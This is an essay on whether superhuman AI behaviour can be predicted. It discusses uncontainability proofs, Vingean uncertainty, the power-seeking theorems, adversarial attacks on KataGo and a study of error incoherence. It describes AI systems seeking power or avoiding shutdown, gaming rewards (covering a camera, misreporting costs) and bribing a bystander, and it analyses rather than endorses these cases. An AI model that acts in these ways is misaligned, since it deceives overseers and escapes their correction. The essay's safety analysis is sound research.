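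Time causes another problem for the proof. Vinge's "weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human's that runs perhaps a million times faster. A person could in principle reach every decision such a mind reaches, but would need more than eleven days to do one second of its thinking. The third step fails because the person can make the same decisions and is still far inferior. This doesn't help a forecaster, who would work out the AI's decision only after the AI had made it, and so could explain it but not predict it.

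In some cases, a smarter mind is easy to predict. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a smarter opponent has no advantage. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and that such a program is fully explainable. Outside games, if only one firm in the world makes a certain valve, a manager knows where her AI will order it.

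The essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to strengthen the proof. An agent needs a model of its environment to work out where its actions will lead, and a more intelligent agent generally has a better model. To predict the agent's choice, an observer would have to reproduce that model's predictions, which an observer with a worse model can't do. On this account, prediction gets gradually harder as AI systems improve, and eventually becomes impossible. The essay argues that the observer couldn't make up for a worse model with a simpler or faster method, because training also pushes intelligent agents towards speed and simplicity, and artificial neural networks already run much faster than brains.

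This is a good reason to expect prediction to get harder, but it doesn't show that prediction becomes impossible, because a model can be worse overall and still be right about the one fact that determines a choice. The AI may know far more about world shipping than the manager does, but if she knows that the port of Rotterdam is closed on Tuesday, she can predict that nothing will leave from there that day. Yampolskiy himself treats unpredictability as a matter of degree. He suggests measuring it by how much an observer's beliefs change after seeing what the system does, and offers the rule of thumb that this surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence, though he gives no data for the rule.

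Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make a 100% safe AI impossible, though people can still build safer ones, but the proof doesn't establish that impossibility. The manager can be certain that no order will exceed €10,000 if she knows the bank will refuse any larger payment, even if she can't predict which orders the AI will place. She may be wrong to trust the bank, especially if the AI can find a way around it, but that is a separate problem from being unable to predict the next order.

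### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper used a similar argument for a different purpose. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that social scientists could discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course, as many Marxists thought they could. The argument in his preface runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
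2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover in the future.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history, insofar as it depends on new knowledge.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. If people knew today what they will find out tomorrow, they wouldn't be finding it out tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted the invention of the wheel would have to explain what a wheel is, and by doing so would have invented it.

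Popper and Yampolskiy both argue that a sufficiently good prediction would already give the predictor the thing predicted, which is a piece of knowledge for Popper and an ability for Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy compares two minds, one more intelligent than the other, but Popper's argument applies even to a single mind. A society can't predict its own discoveries even if all its members are equally clever, and Popper applied the point to calculating machines as well as to scientists. A superhuman AI therefore couldn't completely forecast its own behaviour if that behaviour depended on things it had yet to learn.

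Popper's argument has an advantage over Yampolskiy's because it doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that whoever predicts a decision could have made it. If a superhuman AI bases its actions on discoveries that nobody has made yet, nobody can describe those actions fully in advance. Reading its weights doesn't get around this, and neither does running a copy, because a copy that runs ahead and reports the discovery has made the discovery earlier.

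The argument rules out predicting what a discovery will be, but people can still predict that somebody will make one, and often what it will be good for. A battery company may have good reason to expect cells that cost half as much within ten years, without knowing what will be in them. Popper himself allowed that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. In the case of the purchasing AI, his argument means that the manager can't describe a new way of saving money before anyone has thought of it, but she can still expect the AI to find one.

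### Programs that no program can check

The most mathematical argument comes from the theory of computation. A program either finishes or runs forever, and while it's sometimes easy to see which, in other cases nobody knows. One example is a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will run forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove without success since 1742.

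The halting problem is to find a general method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such method exists. Suppose somebody had written a checker that was always right. One could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker outputs "it stops", the program loops forever, and if the checker outputs "it runs forever", the program stops. Either way the checker is wrong, so no checker can always be right. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

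Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no general method can sort all programs into the two groups. For instance, no method can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password, or for every pair of programs whether they stop on exactly the same inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to how a program is written, such as its number of lines, which can simply be counted.

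Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence is harmless. They wanted to know whether a checker could take any program *R* and any input *D*, and correctly answer whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. Their proof turns the halting problem into this one:

1. Suppose that such a harm checker exists.
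2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out an action that harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful action if *T* stops on *I*, and never reaches it otherwise. It therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. By applying the harm checker to the new program, one could find out whether *T* stops on *I*, whatever *T* and *I* are.
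5. Turing and Church proved that no method can do this, so the harm checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, and it rules out a harm checker of any intelligence, even one written by a superintelligence. But it doesn't show that intelligent programs are harder to predict than stupid ones, because the program in the second step doesn't need to be intelligent.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program, and that at least one of the things it can do harms people. They conclude that nobody can contain it. But a program that can simulate every other program may still be provably harmless, for instance if it always throws the results away. Whether the constructed program does harm is undecidable because its harmful action waits for an arbitrary calculation to finish. The theorem doesn't establish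 whether a particular AI's harmful actions would depend on its calculations in this way.

The theorem is about all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out checking particular ones. Rice's theorem implies that no method can tell for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers have proved that many sorting programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues give the busy beaver problem as an example, and part of it has since been solved. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No general method can find it for every size. In 2016, people knew the answer for sizes up to four. The record holder of size five wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that about 40 rival programs would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration used a proof assistant to settle all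 the remaining cases and confirmed that the record holder was the busy beaver. The general problem is still undecidable, and size six is much harder than size five. One program of that size, found in 2010, writes more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols before it stops.

A checker can also err on the side of caution by allowing a program to run only if it finds a proof that the program is harmless. Such a checker would never let a harmful program through. The theorem implies only that it would also block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this approach by definition, because they call a machine containable only if the control strategy stops it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. Computability theory doesn't establish how many useful programs a cautious checker would have to block, which matters in practice because a checker that blocks everything is safe but useless.

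Developers can also restrict the design. They already use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, for critical tasks such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this works only for very limited programs and inputs. They say that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors, a general programming language, and the state of the world as its input. Their proof doesn't support this claim about what a useful AI needs, though the claim may well be true. Developers could also verify only part of a system. For example, the code around the purchasing AI's model could contain a short routine that rejects any order above the limit. Programmers could verify this routine without knowing anything about the model. They would then know that every order the AI places through the routine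 is within the limit, but not whether those orders are wise.

Finally, one can ask whether a program will stop within a set number of steps, such as a million. This is decidable, because one can run the program for that many steps and see. Even the full halting problem is decidable for a computer with finite memory and no new input, since the computer must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. But a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so a repeat could take far too long to wait for, and running the program to find out is practical only when the run is short.

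The manager of a superhuman purchasing AI could often predict its next order exactly. She could give a copy of the AI today's emails and price lists, use the same random numbers, and see which order it produces before the original sends one. Neither Yampolskiy's proof nor the halting problem rules this out if she can use machines. But to predict next month's orders, she would also have to simulate the suppliers' answers, and some processes can't be predicted much faster than by letting them run. She would still have to judge whether today's order is a good one.

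Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already live with this kind of uncertainty. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, yet people reasonably open apps all day. The researchers doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reasons for their doubt would have to come from what such a system is like and how people test it.

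### Options that nobody thought of

So far, the predictor has known what the possible actions are, but an AI might do something the predictor hadn't considered. For example, a manager trying to guess which supplier her AI will choose might list twenty names and give each a probability. The AI might then redesign the packaging so that the company no longer needs the part, which wasn't an option on her list.

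Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if a human mind can't take in all of its possible strategies. The entry calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use facts that people don't know to form strategies that they wouldn't recognise as successful even if they saw them beforehand. Its example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring cold water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

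This is worse than ordinary uncertainty. A forecaster whose probabilities add up to 100% over a list of options has given every other option a probability of zero, and under the usual rule for updating probabilities, no later evidence can raise a zero. The forecaster can avoid this by reserving some probability, say 30%, for "something I haven't thought of". That may be well calibrated if similar lists have failed about 30% of the time. But it doesn't tell anyone what to guard against, so it's hard for a manager to choose a safeguard as specific as a spending limit on orders.

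The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero faced an easier problem. They could see every legal move on the board, and they often considered the right one but ranked it too low. In business, politics or engineering, nobody can list every possible action.

Arbital notes that an AI could be less competent than a human overall and still surprise everyone by searching among possibilities that people find hard to explore. Many well-known stories about programs doing something unexpected fit this description. They show that AI systems can find options their makers overlooked, but they are poor evidence that the makers overlooked them because they weren't intelligent enough.

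How far strong uncontainability extends depends on the domain. Yampolskiy quotes two arguments for expecting a lot of it. The first is that some domains are rich and poorly understood, such as human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence each other. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

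He also quotes two arguments on the other side. The first is that people know some domains very well. Chemists, for example, understand reactions in enough detail to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive chemicals. The second, which is weaker evidence, is that no aliens have arrived. Their absence would be even harder to explain if the laws of physics had a loophole that allowed faster-than-light travel, so even the most powerful agents possible in this universe probably can't travel faster than light.

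Understanding a domain well helps people predict an agent only if the agent stays inside that domain. Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions for a person to know them all, but a tic-tac-toe program runs on a physical computer. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. Someone who had checked every possible game would not have considered this.

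## The view that its results can be predicted though its actions cannot

Someone who had checked every tic-tac-toe position would not have predicted that the program would offer a bystander $20,000 for a punch. But anyone who knew that the program was extremely capable and was trying to win could have predicted that it would win, without thinking of bribery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, thinks that people dealing with a smarter agent can normally predict what it will achieve but not what it will do.

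### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would guess that either man would make the best move he himself could find. Believing that Kasparov is better changes how he expects a game between them to end, but not which moves he expects.

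He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where in the city they started, only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the streets. Astronomers, by contrast, predict the positions of the planets by calculating forward step by step from where the planets are now.

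Results can be much easier to predict than the actions that produce them. Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of *E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A world champion is rated about 800 points above a good club player. Then 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the champion's expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and the club player will almost certainly lose.

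Now suppose the club player tries to predict the champion's moves and has a 60% chance of guessing each one correctly. The chance of guessing all the moves in a 40-move game is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million. The 60% is an assumption, but even at 95% per move, the club player would guess every move in only about one game in eight.

Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the result it will reach. The name is slightly odd, because Vernor Vinge thought that people could know nothing about what such agents would bring about. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument in the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the example of the chess program Stockfish 17, whose moves they can't predict, though they can predict that it would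 beat them. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it will get harder to predict exactly what the systems will do, but easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

### Why a random player is different

A thought experiment by Yudkowsky answers the objection that the chess calculation only shows that vague predictions are easier than precise ones. The objection is based on the fact that a vast number of final positions count as a win for the champion, whereas he plays only one sequence of moves. In the thought experiment, Yudkowsky writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move in every position. A computer then picks its moves at random with these probabilities. On every turn, Yudkowsky's prediction for the computer is the same as it would be for Kasparov in the same position. Yet he expects to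 beat the computer easily and to lose badly to Kasparov.

His reaction to a surprising move also depends on who makes it. Suppose he gave a queen sacrifice a 1% chance. If the computer makes it, the random draw has probably picked a bad move, and he expects to win sooner. If Kasparov makes it, Kasparov must have judged it better than every alternative, so it is probably much better than it looked. The more a strong player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. He can hold these expectations together only because he can't work out all the consequences of the rules of chess. If he could, he would know which moves were good, and Kasparov would no longer surprise him in this way.

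So in addition to his guesses about the moves, Yudkowsky knows that Kasparov chooses each move for where it leads.

Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that nobody can calculate how a pinball will bounce off the bumpers, yet it also predictably ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another commenter replied that anyone who knew the chances of each bounce could work out from them that the ball would reach the bottom. But knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win, as the random player shows.

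Another commenter proposed a better comparison, a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat measures the temperature and corrects any deviation, so on a cold night the heating runs more and the room stays at 20°C.

A thermostat can keep the room at 20°C only if the heater is powerful enough for the weather. Similarly, we can predict that Kasparov will win only if his opponent is weaker. If he plays an equal, *d* is zero and the formula gives 0.5, even though we know both players want to win. So if several superhuman AIs have conflicting goals, we can't tell from their intelligence alone which one will achieve its goals.

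### The goal has to be known

Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of the game because he knows Kasparov's goal. A chess program rated 800 points above its opponent would score about 0.99 if it was trying to win, and close to 0 if it was trying to lose, since it could give away its pieces. If its owner tossed a coin to choose between these goals, someone who didn't know how the coin landed should expect a score of about 0.5, the same as for two equal players. They could predict from the program's skill that the game would probably be one-sided, but not who would win.

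With trained AI systems, people are often in this position, because developers can't simply decide which goal a system ends up with. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Pessimism about AI Safety*, therefore argue that people still need to predict a system's behaviour even if they talk about its goals. They agree that nobody has to predict each move of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but they argue that people do have to predict whether a system's behaviour will tend to lead to acceptable results, such as ones in which humanity survives. They think that claiming to know the system's goal either assumes the answer to this question or depends on technology that nobody has. They consider three things that a goal could be.

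A goal might be a summary of what a system does. On this view, "rabbits want carrots" means that rabbits tend to eat them. But then we would have to know that an AI tends not to hurt people before we could know that it doesn't want to.

A goal might instead be something the system has learned in training. Suppose developers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth, and it becomes good at this. They may conclude that its goal is to solve labyrinths. But when it leaves the laboratory and gets some red paint, it paints the ground, because the goal it learned was to have red ground.

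Finally, engineers might build the goal in directly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a goal would solve the prediction problem, but they call the idea a technological fantasy because the most promising AI systems get their abilities from training.

The charge of circularity is too strong. A manager who has watched her purchasing AI pick the cheapest reliable supplier in 10,000 orders can infer that it wants low prices from reliable suppliers, and use this to predict order 10,001. This is ordinary reasoning from past cases to a new one. But like the tide records that James Cook took to Queensland, past orders may be a poor guide to new conditions. A robot that wants to solve labyrinths and a robot that wants red ground can have identical records until someone gives them paint, which the second robot could use to make red ground without solving a labyrinth.

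Even when people know a system's goal for certain, that goal determines only part of the outcome. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Someone who knew the goal would have correctly predicted that the system would find a cure, but would have missed the tumours, which mattered most to everyone alive. This problem is easy to miss in chess, where only the result matters.

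### Means that suit almost any goal

A forecaster who doesn't know an AI's final goal may still be able to predict some of its instrumental goals. If explorers found a giant alien machine that collected and distributed energy very efficiently, they could guess that somebody designed it for a purpose, even with no idea what it was, since energy is useful for nearly everything.

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their other goals. In 2012, Nick Bostrom put forward a more general version, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. In an older example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine assigned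 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Such a machine might turn the whole planet, including the people on it, into computing equipment, even if it had no hostility toward them.

If the thesis is true, people can predict that a superhuman AI would tend, for example, to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They can predict this before anyone has built one, and without knowing its ultimate goals or how its network works.

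### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this idea. They wanted to find out whether the prediction follows from the structure of an agent's situation, because critics had suggested that people who worry about power-hungry machines are just imagining that machines are like humans.

The agent acts in a Markov decision process, a simple model of the world with a finite number of states, and actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards.

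Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the most reward that an agent can collect if it starts in state *s*, and *R*(*s*) the reward for being in *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. Then

power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. For example, suppose a robot is at a fork. If it goes left, it switches off forever. If it goes right, it enters a hallway that leads to a library and a garden, and it can stay forever in whichever it prefers. Suppose each state, including being off, has a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that is off has no choices left, so the power of that state is the average of one random number, which is ½. In the hallway, the robot can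 take the larger of two random numbers, which is ⅔ on average. Going right therefore gives the robot more power.

Whether going right is also optimal depends on the rewards. Suppose being off is worth 1, while the library and the garden are worth 0. Then the robot should go left. If the library or the garden is worth 1 instead, and the other two outcomes are worth 0, it should go right. Going right is therefore optimal in two of the three arrangements. It is also optimal in two-thirds of the ways to assign any three different rewards, as long as the rewards depend only on where the robot ends up.

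The general theorem extends this kind of counting to much more complicated worlds. If the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, with different states arranged in the same pattern, then most reward functions make it optimal to go where there are more options. The theorem defines "most" by swaps like those above, so the result doesn't depend on rewards being random. Turner and colleagues note that the pattern exists in many environments where somebody can shut down or destroy the agent, because an agent that is off can't do anything else.

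The theorem is about optimal policies, which real AI systems don't follow. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and they expected later work to deal with trained systems. In a chapter of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner translates the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

A bigger obstacle to using the theorem for prediction is that it describes most possible reward functions, whereas developers choose particular ones. A developer who rewards the robot for switching off on request has deliberately picked one of the exceptions. Concluding that a particular AI will probably seek power therefore requires some reason to think that whether a goal favours seeking power has little effect on whether training produces it. The theorem does show that goals favouring switching off are the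 exception in these environments, so developers with little control over which goals their systems acquire shouldn't count on getting one by luck.

### Useful doesn't mean pursued

Thorstad argues that people who predict disaster from instrumental convergence run together three different claims. He calls them goal realization, goal pursuit and catastrophic goal pursuit:

- Goal realization means that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
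- Goal pursuit means that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit means that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The prediction of disaster requires that an AI would pursue instrumental goals to a catastrophic degree (catastrophic goal pursuit), but many definitions of instrumental convergence state only that achieving those goals would help an agent achieve its other goals (goal realization). Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people seek some money and influence, but hardly any try to take over the world, partly because they don't want to.

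Arguments that move from the usefulness of AI systems to catastrophe usually claim that developers will build systems with goals that people wouldn't want. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some degree, but he thinks a small flaw in a system's goals isn't enough to cause catastrophe. For example, a system that valued green tea slightly too much would have an undesirable goal but wouldn't threaten anyone. The argument works only if systems care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, or care about something else so much that it outweighs everything.

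Training has gone wrong in some well-known cases. One agent, rewarded for having as few visibly unwatered tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that modern language models understand much better what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave moral reasons.

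That conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the laboratories and nobody was questioning it. It shows that the model can predict what people would object to, which a fraudster can do too. Neither the theorems nor a conversation with a chatbot can establish whether real systems have shown the predicted drives.

The bank example is more convincing. An agent may find power useful and still not pursue it, because it also wants other things. To predict how far a superhuman AI would go to gain power, a forecaster has to know what else it wants and how strongly. But instrumental convergence was supposed to make predictions possible without this knowledge. A defender of the thesis could reply that few possible goals include the restraint of a decent human being, and that the temptation grows with an agent's abilities, since a superhuman AI could gain far more than a bank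 robber. This is a good reason to worry, but it depends on how likely training is to produce such restraint, which we can't estimate from the thesis.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test how much convergence there is, asking which choices would still tend to be rational for an agent with randomly selected desires. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and give it more choices later. The last bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result. But he found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find at best weakly support Bostrom's expectation of a catastrophe.

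A cautious forecaster can still predict that, other things being equal, a capable agent will probably avoid losing options it might need. The manager should not be surprised if her purchasing AI prefers short contracts to long ones or keeps a second supplier in reserve, but she can't infer from this that it will try to take over the company.

### Go programs that lose to amateurs

Even if people know an AI's goal, they can't predict the result without assuming that it will pursue that goal competently and consistently in whatever situation it meets. Go programs have shown that this assumption can fail even for a superhuman system whose goal nobody doubts.

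KataGo is a freely available program that plays Go better than any human. In 2022, a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave began training other programs solely to beat it. Their best attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it's too late. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur, learned the method and, without computer help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

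By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about one point in 300 games. The formula failed here because a rating summarises results against the usual kinds of opponents, and none of these had been looking for this mistake. "KataGo will beat any amateur" was an observed regularity, and it stopped holding once somebody deliberately changed the conditions.

Attempts to repair the programs have only partly succeeded. In 2024, members of the same team reported testing three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these protected the programs against known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat the repaired program.

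A general superhuman AI might do better than KataGo, which doesn't learn during a game, because it could notice that it was losing in a strange way and change its approach. But the AI's makers couldn't infer from its results against ordinary opponents that it had no such weakness. The possibility of a hidden weakness is mildly encouraging for people who fear that AI will pursue a bad goal, but less so for people who hope to rely on it to pursue a good one.

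### Is intelligence a hot mess?

KataGo made the same mistake repeatedly. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein raised a different possibility, the hot mess theory of intelligence. He suspected that as agents get more intelligent, their behaviour becomes harder to explain as the pursuit of any single goal. Humans, for example, are the smartest animals, and they often change their minds and sabotage their own plans.

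He tested this on 14 colleagues and acquaintances, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed animals and other organisms, famous people, organisations and AI models, 60 in all. Five people then ranked these by intelligence, and six others by coherence, meaning how well a fixed set of goals could explain their behaviour. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

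This experiment, which Sohl-Dickstein calls a pilot, measured the raters' opinions. They agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that clever agents may seem incoherent only because people don't understand their plans. An agent could also become less coherent and still achieve more. If its abilities doubled but the share of them put to consistent use fell by a quarter, it would be 50% more effective.

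*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used measurements instead of opinions. The study came from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of its researchers. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All are reasoning models from 2025 that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would object to being disconnected. For most tasks, the researchers ran each question at least 30 times.

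They divided a model's error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

In a made-up example, a model always fails the same three questions out of ten. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. On each of the three questions it fails, the model's average score is 0, so bias² is 1 and variance is 0. On the other seven, bias² and variance are both 0. Averaged over all ten questions, the error is 0.3, all of it from bias, so the error-incoherence is 0.

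A different model fails each question in three runs out of ten. Its average score on each question is 0.7, which is 0.3 below the correct score, so bias² is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The error is again 0.3, but the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3 = 0.7.

The manager would have to deal with these two models differently. If her purchasing AI always mishandled orders for the same three products, she could order those herself. If it mishandled three orders in ten at random, she couldn't tell which ones to place herself, but she could catch many of the mistakes by running it several times and comparing the answers.

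### What the study found

The most consistent result is that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This held across all the tasks and models. Since models reason longer on harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question. Errors were clearly more incoherent among runs with more reasoning than usual for that question than among runs with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

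The effect of model size on incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. The larger models made fewer mistakes on both kinds of question.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that moves towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

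A small chance of error at each step can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the task. It has about a 67% chance of getting through 40 steps, but only about a 2% chance of getting through 400. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten such mistakes, its chance of getting through 400 steps rises to about 67%. The friend driving to the airport arrives because he can turn round after a wrong turn. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up unless something corrects it, and that correction is often impossible when an action is irreversible. When they combined up to 32 answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An action such as sending an order can't be repeated and averaged in this way.

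Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the study

Critics objected that "incoherence" is a misleading name. Error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes. In the made-up example above, a model that failed every question in one run out of a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 0.99, even though it did what it was supposed to do 99% of the time. A broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would score 0. A superhuman AI could therefore have highly incoherent errors and still pursue its goal very effectively. The researchers accepted part of this criticism and revised their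 online summary to clarify that the measure concerns only errors.

The critics also thought that the paper emphasised the wrong results. They said that in most comparisons, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the researchers answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, but that greater intelligence didn't consistently make errors more coherent, a weaker claim that fits the data.

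Another critic questioned the finding that longer reasoning goes with more varied errors. For some questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers plausible, while a long one can make a case for almost any answer. Long runs would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, and the experiment wouldn't reveal anything about the models. The critic didn't dispute the correlation itself. But people who want to predict a more capable model need to know its cause, because the pattern might not hold for a model that reasons differently.

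The study also has a limitation that matters especially for superhuman AI. Measuring bias requires knowing the correct result, so the researchers used tasks with an answer key or an automatic test. They couldn't measure whether a model had a hidden goal of its own. They also believe that their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted, but rewards elsewhere often don't. The researchers worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, more capable models will pursue it more reliably. For example, if a company rewards its purchasing AI for low costs in the monthly report, the manager can safely predict that a more capable version will report low costs, even in months when the company spent a lot.

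## Whether a more intelligent mind would be more benevolent: the arguments

Some philosophers think greater intelligence would tend to make agents kinder. If so, a company that rewards its purchasing AI for reporting low costs would have less to fear, because a clever enough AI would see that the manager wanted real savings and would want her to have them. Others think an agent of any intelligence could want nearly anything, and still others think what an AI wants will depend on how people train it.

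### Learning ethics along with everything else

The philosopher Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically, such as harm or a broken promise. If so, ethics would not be a separate part that developers add to a finished intelligence, and nobody could remove it without damaging the system's general ability to solve problems.

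Railton draws on research about children. A baby depends on the adults around her, so she has to work out what they want and whom she can rely on. By nine months she can tell what other people are trying to do, and by sixteen months she can connect their means to their ends. At three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, so they aren't simply copying adults' values. Railton thinks children acquire ethics much as language software acquires grammar, by learning from many examples without anyone programming in the rules.

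Railton also polled his students about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In one version, they can stop it by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of it and die. Between 60% and 70% said they should not. In another version, they can wave the five workers to safety, but a sixth will see the gesture, step onto the track and die. Here 70% to 90% said they should wave. In both versions a gesture leads to one death, so that can't explain the difference. But most students would trust a roommate less if he had beckoned, and just as much as before if he had waved. Railton thinks the students imagine what kind of person would make each gesture, using the same mental models with which they predict people's behaviour.

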